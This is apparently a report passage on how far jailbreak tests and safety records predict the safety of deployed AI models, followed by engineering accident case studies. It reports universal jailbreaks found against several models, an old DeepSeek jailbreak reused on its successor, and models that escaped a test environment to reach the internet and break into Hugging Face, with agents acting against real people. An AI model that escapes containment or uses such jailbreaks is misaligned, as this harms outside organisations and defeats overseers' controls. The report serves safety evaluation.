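| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

For cyberattacks alone, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost for Grok at $24. Its cost figures assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

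The figures for Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol are statistical lower bounds, because the search found no universal jailbreaks on either model. By the rule of three, if none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%. The 67 techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so as many as 300,000 of them could still be universal jailbreaks. The expert's 500 attacks are stronger evidence, since 77% of them were universal on Grok, compared with 6% of the random ones. But they came from one person, who did not tailor them to any particular model.

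The automatic grading also makes the zeros less reassuring. When FAR.AI's staff checked 600 responses by hand, they found that the grader had missed 24% of the real successes, including 11% of those on cyberattacks and about a third of those on biology. If it missed successes evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach 75% in the automatic count. Timm and colleagues argue that this does not affect the ranking of the models, which seems right given the size of the gap. The missed successes matter more if someone reads a zero as proof that none of the attacks was a universal jailbreak.

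FAR.AI also tested earlier models from three of the companies. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks, and neither did their successors, so the earlier results predicted the later ones well for Anthropic and OpenAI. Grok's results were less consistent. The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains the newer model had about as many as the older one or more. Relying on Grok 4.3's results would therefore have overestimated Grok 4.5's vulnerability in biology and underestimated it in some of the other domains.

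Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards, including filters and programs that monitor a model's reasoning or internal activity. Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute also suggest that such work helps. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time the institute's testers needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, though they still broke every model. Differences in capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance, so a developer cannot assume that a more capable model will be harder to jailbreak.

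### A clean result for a model with known jailbreaks

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI had found some only weeks earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, describes several rounds of testing in which AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI improved the safeguards in response. In every round up to that point, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, apparently without making it less capable.

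The two results do not contradict each other, because the tests differed in almost every respect:

| | AISI | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| When | Before the launch, in several rounds | The week of 13 July, after the launch |
| Attacks | Revised as the safeguards changed | Fixed in advance |
| Knowledge of the safeguards | Exact policy wording, the monitor's reasoning and live feedback | What any customer can see |
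| Tasks | Included long tasks with tools | Chat replies only |

Before launching the model, OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks that AISI had reported. FAR.AI's test cannot show whether this succeeded, since nothing suggests that its 1,500 attacks included those jailbreaks. AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. As of late October 2026, AISI's blog listed no post about its tests, so the public account of them was OpenAI's.

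AISI's inside access makes its result less worrying. Real attackers do not see why a monitor blocked them, and OpenAI can suspend their accounts while they experiment, so they would need longer, though how much longer is unknown. But the jailbreaks were universal, the kind that OpenAI considers most important to prevent. OpenAI reasons that a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model, so an attacker who needs a new trick for each exchange will make slow progress, whereas a universal jailbreak removes the need for new tricks.

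The same thing had happened with the previous model, GPT-5.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak using fixed attacks, but AISI found one in six hours, according to The Decoder, and could not verify OpenAI's final fix. These are only two cases, but they fit the laboratory results on published defences, in which a low success rate for fixed attacks was poor evidence of how well a defence would hold against attackers who adapt.

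OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on one graphics processor to search for universal jailbreaks. The best one completed 10% of a set of cyber tasks with the safeguards on. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the same jailbreak completed none, but this result applies only to that one attack. OpenAI acknowledges that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model and says it aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

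SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gave a less favourable picture of the same model than FAR.AI's test did. The model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%, and it answered 99% of the safe ones. SecureBio measured how well the model distinguishes dangerous biology from harmless biology, and FAR.AI measured whether one trick works on most of a list of weapons requests. A model can do well on one test and poorly on the other, so a buyer who has seen only one of these results could easily misjudge the model.

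Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and the US government restricted it three days later because of a jailbreak for cyberattacks. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak by the time the model returned on 1 July. FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later, so the clean result is evidence about the newly repaired safeguards, not about the ones that customers used in the first days after the release.

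### An old jailbreak for a new model

In May 2026 FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with open weights, which means that anyone can download it. Unlike the developers of the previous two models, its developer had apparently not responded to known jailbreaks. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report in *Security Stress Test* that the model refused every harmful request they made directly. But a jailbreak that somebody had posted on social media for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked on every request without any changes, and using it took about 15 minutes.

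Two other attacks, one developed in 45 minutes and the other in two and a half hours, each succeeded 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model was nearly as good at biology, chemistry and programming as the original. FAR.AI later used a jailbroken copy of the model to help write the requests for its comparison of the four companies.

A test with only direct requests would have given this model a perfect score without revealing the weakness it had inherited. The easiest useful test would have been to run every known jailbreak of V3.2 on V4-Pro before the release. Failing would have been strong evidence that something was wrong, but passing would have been weak evidence of safety, since developers often block the exact text of a well-known jailbreak while leaving the underlying trick usable. FAR.AI therefore adapted most of the published techniques for its four-company comparison instead of copying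 them.

Open weights make the failure harder to correct. DeepSeek can add filters to its own service or release a new version, but it cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. Any assurance for those copies has to hold against every jailbreak discovered later, which seems unlikely because their safeguards failed against a jailbreak from the previous generation.

### Isolation that did not hold

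Developers also rely on isolation to keep models from doing damage during tests. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, the models got past the security measures meant to contain them. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased experimental model. According to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), OpenAI later found that the incident had affected more outside organisations than it first reported.

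OpenAI disclosed that its models had also reached the internet when an outside company, Irregular, ran tests that were meant to be offline. In a separate case, agents that AISI had deliberately given internet access took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The outside testers' incidents involved reduced safeguards, so they are poor evidence of how the models treat ordinary customers.

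A developer who tests a dangerous ability before release assumes that the test itself can do no harm, and that assumption needs its own evidence. A test environment that contained earlier models may not contain one that is better at finding security flaws, which is the ability being tested. For this reason, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators should start work during training instead of just before release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*.

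### School buses and a good safety record

A system can also fail in an unusual situation without an attacker or a dangerous new ability. In September 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped for a school bus that had its stop arm out, then drove around it while children were getting off. The US road-safety regulator opened an investigation the following month. By then, Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver, and the company reported that they had one-twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians as human drivers did.

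By late November 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses. Waymo changed the software that month, and the recall it issued in December for about 3,000 vehicles consisted of that change. But the district reported more violations after Waymo said it had dealt with the problem. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal body that investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry into more than 20 cases in Austin, none of which had caused an injury.

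The good crash record was compatible with all of this. A crash rate averaged over 100 million miles mostly reflects ordinary driving, and encounters with stopped school buses are a tiny part of those miles. Passing a stopped bus usually does no harm, because a child has to be in the car's path at that moment, so the crash rate would hardly have changed even if the cars had passed every stopped bus they met. A safety case that rested on the average needed a separate claim about school buses, with its own evidence.

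Waymo also needed new evidence to judge its repair. Engineers can test a change in simulation and on closed roads, but this fault had remained after whatever tests Waymo ran before the cars entered service. The later violations were found because Austin's buses carry cameras that record passing cars. In a city without such cameras, the same violations might have gone unreported, and Waymo could then have concluded that its repair worked.

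### Which version is in service?

Waymo could say which software its cars were running, but customers of AI companies often cannot tell which version of a model they are using, or whether a published safety test applies to it. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined this problem at nine companies that offer their own models to programmers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. They define a silent update as a change that materially affects how a system behaves and that the company does not disclose. The change may be to the model, the filter, the standing instructions or the program that decides which model answers a request.

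Abraham and Bucknall scored each company on 29 questions, using only public documents and ordinary access to the models. The average was 44% of the available points. Most companies publish a good deal about safety, but little that would let a customer match it to the product:

| What the company provides | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Safety test results in figures | 7 |
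| A documented way to keep using one fixed version | 5 |
| A safety report that names the exact version tested | 1, in part |
| A way for outsiders to match the model in service to its safety report | 0 |

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7 partly identifies which versions were tested. It states that the evaluations used the final released version, but some of the figures for dangerous abilities are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Programmers can choose a version with a date in its name, but the report does not specify which dated version produced the results.

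A model's name can also stay the same when the model behind it changes. Over nineteen months, DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive releases. It recorded these changes in public release notes, but a business that tested "deepseek-chat" once and never read the notes would have kept citing a result for a model it no longer used.

GPT-5.6 Sol has become another example since FAR.AI tested it. On 6 August OpenAI released a new version in ChatGPT but kept the July version in Codex and ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) distinguishes the versions by month, and OpenAI tested the August one separately. FAR.AI tested the version that programmers could use in mid-July. OpenAI states that the August version has the same safeguards for dangerous abilities. This is a reason to expect a similar result, but it does not replace a new test.

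The same model can also behave differently depending on which company runs it. Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own service does not. Running a model at lower numerical precision is cheaper but can change its answers. Together AI discloses the precision it uses for an open model from OpenAI, but Groq does not disclose it for the same model. If the pharmacy chain moved its chatbot to a cheaper host, the chatbot might use a model with the same name but lose a filter that had contributed to its test result.

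Abraham and Bucknall measured what companies disclose, and they did not find that any company had swapped a tested model for a worse one. The evaluations may accurately describe the models in service. One person did the scoring, although a co-author checked the evidence. Still, technical difficulty does not easily explain the finding that no company offers a complete link. Replicate, which runs other developers' models, identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents, so a customer can check that today's version is identical to the one they tested. Doing this for a whole product would be harder, because the check would also have to cover the filters and standing instructions.

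Customers who want to investigate for themselves may run into legal trouble. Six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking in their terms of service or have broader bans on competitive use that could cover it. Cohere, which had the highest percentage score for disclosure, explicitly prohibits using its service for benchmarking.

### Unreported failures and unknown exposure

Estimating a failure rate requires knowing how many failures occurred and how many opportunities for failure there were. Both numbers are usually missing for deployed AI systems.

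The failures that become public are not a random sample, because companies decide what to disclose about their own products and evaluators who test models before release depend on the companies for access. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, told Axios that this dependence gives evaluators a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Some testers also said they now get days to study a model instead of weeks. A short list of known problems can therefore mean that a model is safe, that its testers ran out of time, or that someone chose not to publish. Laws that require companies to report incidents help with non-publication, but only for failures the company has noticed.

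Openness can also make a company look worse than its competitors. OpenAI reported that AISI had found jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol and expected there would be more. A company that had never invited such testers would have had nothing to report. Ranking companies by the number of public reports would therefore place the more careful company below the less careful one, which is a reason to use tests like FAR.AI's that treat every model alike.

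The number of opportunities for failure is often harder to find than the number of failures. Waymo knows how many miles its cars have driven, but calculating the failure rate in Austin requires knowing how many times they met a school bus with its stop arm out. Twenty violations in 1,000 such meetings would be a rate of 2%, while 20 in 100,000 would be 0.02%. Most parents would accept neither, but the two rates would suggest different faults, and only a fault at the higher rate would show up quickly in a test of the repair.

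Companies that have both test results and observations from real use sometimes cannot compare them. OpenAI forecast how often GPT-5.5 would give forbidden answers in use by replaying old conversations, but then changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly check the forecast against what happened. For the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, the test results did not match the observations. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of its replies were acceptable, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced in ChatGPT, yet a trial with real users showed no increase in undesirable replies. The simulated users were deliberately difficult, which may explain the difference, or the trial may have been too small to detect a rare problem. OpenAI said it would keep monitoring and investigate.

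Misuse is the hardest case because the people who know that a safeguard has failed wanted it to fail. A customer who gets a wrong dose from a pharmacy's chatbot may complain, but someone it helps to plan a poisoning will not. A year without complaints may reassure the pharmacy's managers, but they would hear nothing whether there had been ten failed attempts or 10,000, and they might hear nothing even if a few had succeeded.

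## Accidents in which precedent stood in for new testing

Outsiders rarely learn exactly why an AI system's safeguards failed, because the company holds most of the evidence. Major accidents in older industries are easier to study, because investigators can often obtain the test results, the internal memos and the testimony of the people who made the decisions. In the five cases below, those people trusted a system partly because an earlier one had worked, or because the same one had survived so far.

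### Ariane 5

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 39 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. Its guidance units were practically the same as those on Ariane 4, where the software had worked well. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to a calculation that Ariane 5 did not need.

A guidance unit has to align itself before lift-off by working out which way is down and which way is north. On Ariane 4, the alignment program kept running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode. If the countdown stopped in its last seconds, the launch team could then restart it without waiting at least 45 minutes for a new alignment. Launch teams had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and no use for the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have common software. The program therefore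 went on running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, and the failure happened in five steps:

1. The alignment program calculated a number called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal speed. Ariane 5 flew a different early path from Ariane 4 and had a much higher horizontal speed, so the number became much larger than the engineers had expected.
2. The program converted this number from a 64-bit format, which can hold enormous values, to a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. Nearly 37 seconds into the flight, the value was too large and the conversion failed.
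3. The program had no instructions for handling that failure. The unit's specification required it to shut down after any such error, so it did.
4. The backup unit could not take over. It ran identical software on identical data and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason.
5. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the rocket's main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, the rocket veered sharply, and the force of the air tore it apart.

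The engineers had identified seven variables whose conversion could fail, and protected four of them. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% and believed that these values either had a physical limit or would stay far below the maximum. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against Ariane 5's flight path, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification. The program itself contained no explanation for leaving the three variables unprotected, so an outside reviewer would have had trouble noticing the assumption.

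The supplier had tested the guidance unit rigorously, in some respects beyond what Ariane 5 required, but never with Ariane 5's flight path. Engineers also simulated complete Ariane 5 flights, but with a software model in place of the real guidance units. A ground test could have run the real unit through the Ariane 5 flight path, using a turntable and simulated acceleration signals, and the Board concluded that such a test would have exposed the fault.

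### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) traced the accident to a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters. Each booster was built from steel segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint between them.

The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had based the shuttle's booster on the Air Force's Titan III, one of the most reliable solid rockets ever built, but had changed the features that protected the Titan's seals. In the Titan, the insulation of neighbouring segments fitted tightly together and kept the main force of the hot gas off the single O-ring. The shuttle's O-rings were exposed to that force, with only putty in front of them. The shuttle's joint was also longer, to make room for a second O-ring, and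 bent more easily under pressure.

In a 1977 test, pressure opened the joint by up to 0.052 inches, although Thiokol had calculated that pressure would close it. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, recommended a redesign. He also drafted two memos of protest, the second of which called Thiokol's defence of the design "completely unacceptable". Thiokol apparently never received either memo. In 1982 NASA accepted that the second O-ring might not work as a backup but kept the joint, citing the Titan's record among its reasons.

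On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into an O-ring. The designers had expected no gas to reach the rings. When the damage recurred in 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion could never exceed 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring missing 0.095 inches would still seal. NASA approved further flights based on this 5% margin. In April 1985 a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches, almost twice the calculated maximum, and never sealed. The backup ring held, though gas had damaged it too. NASA's booster manager formally constrained launches in response, but then waived the constraint for every flight that followed.

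The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, thought the margin meaningless. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* describes how officials claimed "a safety factor of three" because one ring had eroded by only a third of the depth at which rings failed in a test. He compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. Engineers build in a safety factor so that no crack appears, and a bridge that cracks has none left. The formula for predicting erosion was also too crude to support a narrow margin, since some of the data it was fitted to were twice as high as the curve.

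The sociologist Diane Vaughan later named this pattern the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). People see something the design did not allow for, nothing terrible follows, and they come to treat it as normal. Feynman found the same pattern in the shuttle's main engines. The usual aviation rule counts a cracked turbine blade as a failure and allows an engine to run for only half as long as two sample engines have run without failing. After blades cracked at 1,375 seconds of equivalent full-power running, NASA set the limit at the same figure, with no safety margin. It then argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed.

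NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. The 24 flights before Challenger gave little evidence of which estimate was right, because even at the engineers' estimate there was a 79% chance that all 24 would return safely.

On the day of the accident, the joints were colder than at any earlier launch, at about 31°F (−1°C) compared with a previous low of 53°F (12°C). In 1985, Thiokol had tested whether a ring stayed in contact with metal that moved away from it, as the metal in a joint does at ignition. At 100°F (38°C) the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F (10°C) it had not regained contact after ten minutes. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, but their managers overruled them.

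The night before the launch, managers did look at how damage related to temperature. They compared only the flights with damage, which were spread fairly evenly between 53°F and 75°F. When the Commission added the flights without damage, it found that seals in the joints between segments had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four of the coldest flights being among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300.

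In 1984, technicians also raised the air pressure they used to check that each joint was sealed. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty and let gas reach the rings, which might have explained some of the pattern. But the Commission's table shows that among the 15 flights after the change, damage appeared in all four cold ones and only two of the 11 warm ones.

Warnings about the joint lost detail as they moved up through NASA. In February 1985, an 18-page analysis named low temperature as a concern, but by the time it reached NASA's top-level review it had been reduced to a one-page chart that did not mention temperature. Headquarters received a full history of the erosion that August, and the Commission judged it detailed enough to have required a repair before the next flight. Yet the people who made the final decision to launch did not know about the joint's recent history or the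 engineers' continuing opposition.

### Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the original 737 in 1967 and amended that certificate for each later model. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer has to show that the changed parts of an aircraft, and any parts the changes affect, meet the applicable standards, but it does not have to reassess the rest.

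The MAX's engines differed in size and position from those on earlier 737s. The Technical Advisory Board (2022), a group of experts that the FAA set up, explains that Boeing added a program called MCAS to keep the MAX handling like the earlier aircraft. MCAS could push the nose down by moving part of the tail. It acted on readings from a sensor that measures the angle at which the aircraft meets the air.

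The FAA asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign authorities to review the certification. In the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), they concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule, but that the rule had a gap. The assessment left out the sensor that fed MCAS because it was unchanged from the previous model and MCAS did not affect it. But one false reading from that sensor could make MCAS push the nose down when nothing was wrong, and preliminary evidence suggested that this had happened in both crashes. The team wanted the rule to cover "areas affecting a change" as well.

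Boeing had also carried over the assumption that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds of a malfunction. MCAS moved the tail surface by 0.27 degrees a second, so a false activation would move it only about 1.1 degrees in that time, which a pilot could easily correct. The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study that supported it, and a NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the fault. A false sensor reading also set off other alarms that could distract the crew. Boeing's assumptions about how crews would handle such a reading came from earlier models, which had no MCAS.

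MCAS also changed during certification. Boeing first designed it for tight turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds and made it much more aggressive, but did not consistently update its safety analyses. Separate groups inside the FAA received fragments of information about MCAS, and few people there could have understood the system as a whole. The reviewers believed that the design would probably have been safer if the FAA had been more closely involved.

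The FAA had already warned in 1997 that a series of small changes, each acceptable by itself, could produce an aircraft substantially different from the original. The first crash was much more specific evidence of the danger. Nine days later, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for the malfunction, but it let the aircraft keep flying until after the second crash.

Whether a new certificate would have prevented the crashes is less clear. A committee appointed by the US Secretary of Transportation asked a wide range of people in aviation. According to its *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), every expert answered that a new certificate would not have led to closer scrutiny or a safer aircraft. Their unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of those interviewed worked for Boeing or for the FAA office that oversaw Boeing, and the committee described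 its approach as collaborative rather than investigative. The argument still has some merit, because a new certificate would have meant re-examining every part of the aircraft, most of which had nothing to do with the crashes, and the same people could still have missed how the sensor and MCAS worked together. Both reviews called for regulators to look harder at how a new part interacts with old ones, and at the combined effect of many changes.

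Reform has been slow. In July 2026 the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee was still sending the FAA recommendations, including one to compare the finished aircraft with a "reference type design" when deciding whether it needs a new certificate. Much of the committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) defines terms such as "substantial change".

### Metal-on-metal hip implants

In the United States, a company can sell many medical devices without a clinical trial if it shows that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. That device may have reached the market the same way. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced such a chain back from the ASR XL, an artificial hip made by DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company. They found 95 earlier devices going back more than five decades. Some of the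 oldest were metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had stopped using because too many needed replacing.

The chain had two weaknesses. First, small differences between successive devices can accumulate into a large one. If a dimension grows by 5% at each step, it is more than two and a half times as large after 20 steps. Second, the procedure required a new device to resemble an older one but did not require proof that the older one had worked well, so a new implant could reach the market because it resembled one that had failed.

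DePuy's ASR XL hip implant had a shallow metal cup and a large metal ball, which could shed metal particles into the surrounding tissue as they rubbed together. No clinical trial had tested the combination before the US regulator cleared it. The first good evidence came from national registers that record every hip replacement and its outcome. Australia's register reported unusually high failure rates from 2007, but DePuy did not recall the implant worldwide until August 2010. By then, surgeons had fitted about 93,000 of the company's ASR hips, and the register for England and Wales indicated that about 13% of patients needed the implant replaced within five years.

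The EU's Code of Practice for AI guards better against such chains of precedent, but its exception for reference models that never had a full assessment is close to the rule for hip implants.

### Fukushima Daiichi

In the 1960s the Tokyo Electric Power Company planned its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height of a 1960 wave from Chile that was the highest on record at a nearby port. Four of the six reactors stood about ten metres above the sea, which seemed ample. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami of about 14 metres flooded those four, knocked out nearly all their power and led to three meltdowns.

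A few decades of measurements provide little information about great tsunamis. If one occurs every 1,000 years on average, a 60-year record has a 94% chance of containing none. However, researchers had found sand that a great tsunami carried far inland in 869. In 2002 a government panel of seismologists warned that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the trench off Japan's Pacific coast.

The Japanese parliament's independent investigation commission (2012) described how TEPCO handled these warnings. The company raised its own estimate of the tsunami height to 5.7 metres in 2002 and made modest changes. In 2008 its engineers used the seismologists' forecast to calculate a possible height of 15.7 metres. Managers doubted the forecast and referred the question to a society of civil engineers for further study. They told the regulator about the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011, four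 days before the tsunami.

The Onagawa nuclear plant, further north and closer to the earthquake, faced a wave of about 13 metres and shut down safely. Its builders had also relied on history, which was a useful guide because they looked at older tsunamis and left room for error, choosing ground nearly 15 metres above the sea.

### The case for reuse

Starting afresh each time would also be risky, because new designs have new faults. Feynman reports that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-rocket flights had failed, about one in 25. Many of the failures came in a rocket's first few flights, before engineers had found its design errors, and he thought one in 50 a fairer figure for mature rockets. The shuttle's main engines had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. If the failure rate had stayed the same, the chance of so few failures in the second half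 would have been about 1%.

The Challenger accident can also be used to argue for reuse, because Thiokol and NASA had relied on the Titan's reputation while departing from its design. A contractor's engineer pointed out in 1984 that the Titan had flown more than 1,000 pressure joints without a failure and that the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail. A closer copy might have been safer, though the shuttle's larger boosters would still have needed their own tests.

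Aviation offers broader but less direct evidence that building on old designs can be safe. According to the Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process, deaths on US airlines fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019, while manufacturers were selling many updated versions of older aircraft. Reuse doesn't explain the whole decline, because training, maintenance and air traffic control also improved, and 1996 was an unusually bad year. But the decline would be hard to explain if building on old designs were generally reckless.

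Accident reports cannot show how risky reuse is, because investigators seldom write about reused designs that worked. Suppose engineers build 1,000 products from proven designs and five fail, while two out of 100 entirely new products fail. Five of the seven accidents then involve reuse, although the new products were four times as likely to fail. Anyone who read only the accident reports would wrongly conclude that reuse was riskier, because they would not see the successes. NASA's managers also reached a wrong conclusion by leaving out the flights without damage.

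Hindsight also distorts how warnings are judged, because an inquiry finds the memo that turned out to be right, while nobody collects the equally worried memos about parts that never failed. In 2019 a Tokyo court acquitted three former TEPCO executives, partly because it did not think the seismologists' forecast was reliable enough to have obliged them to shut the plant. Hindsight is less of a problem in the Challenger case, since the results of the 1985 tests and the record of all 24 previous flights were available before the launch.

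### What the cases share and where they differ

In all five cases, the people in charge relied on an old record to answer a question about a new situation. The records were accurate. Ariane 4's software had worked, and the shuttle had come back 24 times, but nobody had established that these records covered the new flight path, the cold morning or the altered hip implant. As Littlewood and Strigini found with software, engineers had no agreed measure of how similar two cases must be for the record of one to apply to the other.

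The cases differ in what would have helped. Ariane 5 needed one more test, though no one had reason to expect it to fail. For Challenger and Fukushima, worrying results already existed, and another might have been ignored too. Someone needed the duty and the power to act on them. The 737 MAX needed an assessment with a different scope, since Boeing and the FAA could follow the rule correctly and still not examine the sensor together with MCAS. For the hips, a trial before sale would have helped, but some failures take years to appear, so patients also needed a register and a company that responded to it quickly.

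The accidents also differ in what had changed. Engineers had altered the rocket, the aircraft and the implant, so a list of modifications could at least have prompted someone to ask for new evidence. Challenger's joint had hardly changed since its previous flight, but the weather had. At Fukushima, the plant and the sea had changed little, and the main change was in what seismologists knew. A company that reviews its safety case only when it modifies its product would have had no reason to do so before either of these last two accidents.

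## Defences that opponents learned to defeat

Opponents respond to the defences they face, unlike the weather over Challenger or the sea off Fukushima. An army goes round a fortress, codebreakers study the cipher in use, and bacteria that survive a drug leave descendants that survive it too. In laboratory tests of machine-learning defences, an attacker can adapt within hours. In the cases below, adapting usually took years, and somebody often noticed in time to act.

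### The Maginot Line

France built the Maginot Line, a chain of concrete forts, artillery and obstacles, along its border with Germany between 1929 and 1938. Germany had far more men of military age, and the forts let France hold that border with relatively few troops. French generals expected the Germans to go round the Line through Belgium, and planned to meet them there with France's best divisions.

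The French army lightly guarded the Ardennes, a region of wooded hills between the main forts and the Belgian plain. In 1934 Marshal Philippe Pétain, then minister of war, told a Senate committee that the Ardennes was impenetrable provided that the army made special preparations there, but people tended to forget that condition.

In 1938 General André-Gaston Prételat ran a map exercise of a German attack through the Ardennes, the sector where he was due to command the army if war came. He reportedly concluded that the Germans could reach the river Meuse in 60 hours, and other officers accused him of pessimism. On 10 May 1940 the Germans attacked through the Ardennes, and they reached the Meuse in about 57 hours. They crossed it at Sedan on 13 May and reached the Channel a week later, which cut off the Allied armies in Belgium.

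Later, in March 1940, French intelligence also reported bridging equipment and tanks gathering opposite Luxembourg, according to Weapons and Warfare's *The Sedan sector in detail*. But it had more reports of a possible attack through Switzerland, and the army had no clear system for weighing the two sets of reports against each other.

Many historians think the Maginot Line deserves a better reputation. Germany left only a holding force opposite it. The historian Karl-Heinz Frieser, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Fall of France*, notes that the first three drafts of the German plan put the main attack in Belgium, just as the French expected. The French still held most of the big forts at the armistice in June, although German troops had by then broken through weaker stretches where the French had withdrawn their supporting troops.

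On this view, the worst mistakes were elsewhere. In a paper, the French army (Armée de Terre, 2019) blames the decision to advance into Belgium, which left no significant reserve for an attack further south. It also stresses that the Germans took a great risk in the Ardennes. If the French had kept a reserve behind Sedan, their other assumptions might not have led to defeat.

The forts therefore did roughly what their designers intended, and France still fell in six weeks. An inspection of the forts would have found little wrong, but France needed to know that Germany could not break through anywhere, and strengthening one part of the border made an attack on the other parts more likely. The pharmacy's text filter has the same limitation once the chatbot can open photographs, because improving the filter gives attackers more reason to send pictures.

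### Enigma

The fall of France was obvious, but Germany's armed forces used the Enigma cipher machine until 1945 without ever establishing that their enemies were reading many of the messages it encrypted.

Enigma passed each letter through a set of rotating wheels that kept changing the substitution. According to Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence*, its manufacturer advertised more than 15 million million possible substitutions for each letter. That was a good defence against an enemy who tried them one by one. Polish mathematicians instead worked out the wiring of the wheels in the 1930s and built machines to check likely settings quickly. They shared their methods with Britain and France shortly before the war. The British then exploited careless German habits, such as repeating the same message word for word in several keys.

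Within months of invading Poland, Germany had strong evidence that Enigma had been broken. *Der Fall WICHER*, Meyer's internal history for the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes how German codebreakers found decrypted German messages among captured Polish papers in late 1939. They investigated then and several more times during the war, but Enigma stayed in service after each inquiry.

The German investigators wanted to know how the Poles had read Enigma, but nobody they questioned could tell them. The captured officers knew that their bureau had read it, but only a few young mathematicians understood the method, and the investigators never questioned them. Without an explanation, the investigators could suppose that the Poles had merely benefited from occasional operator mistakes.

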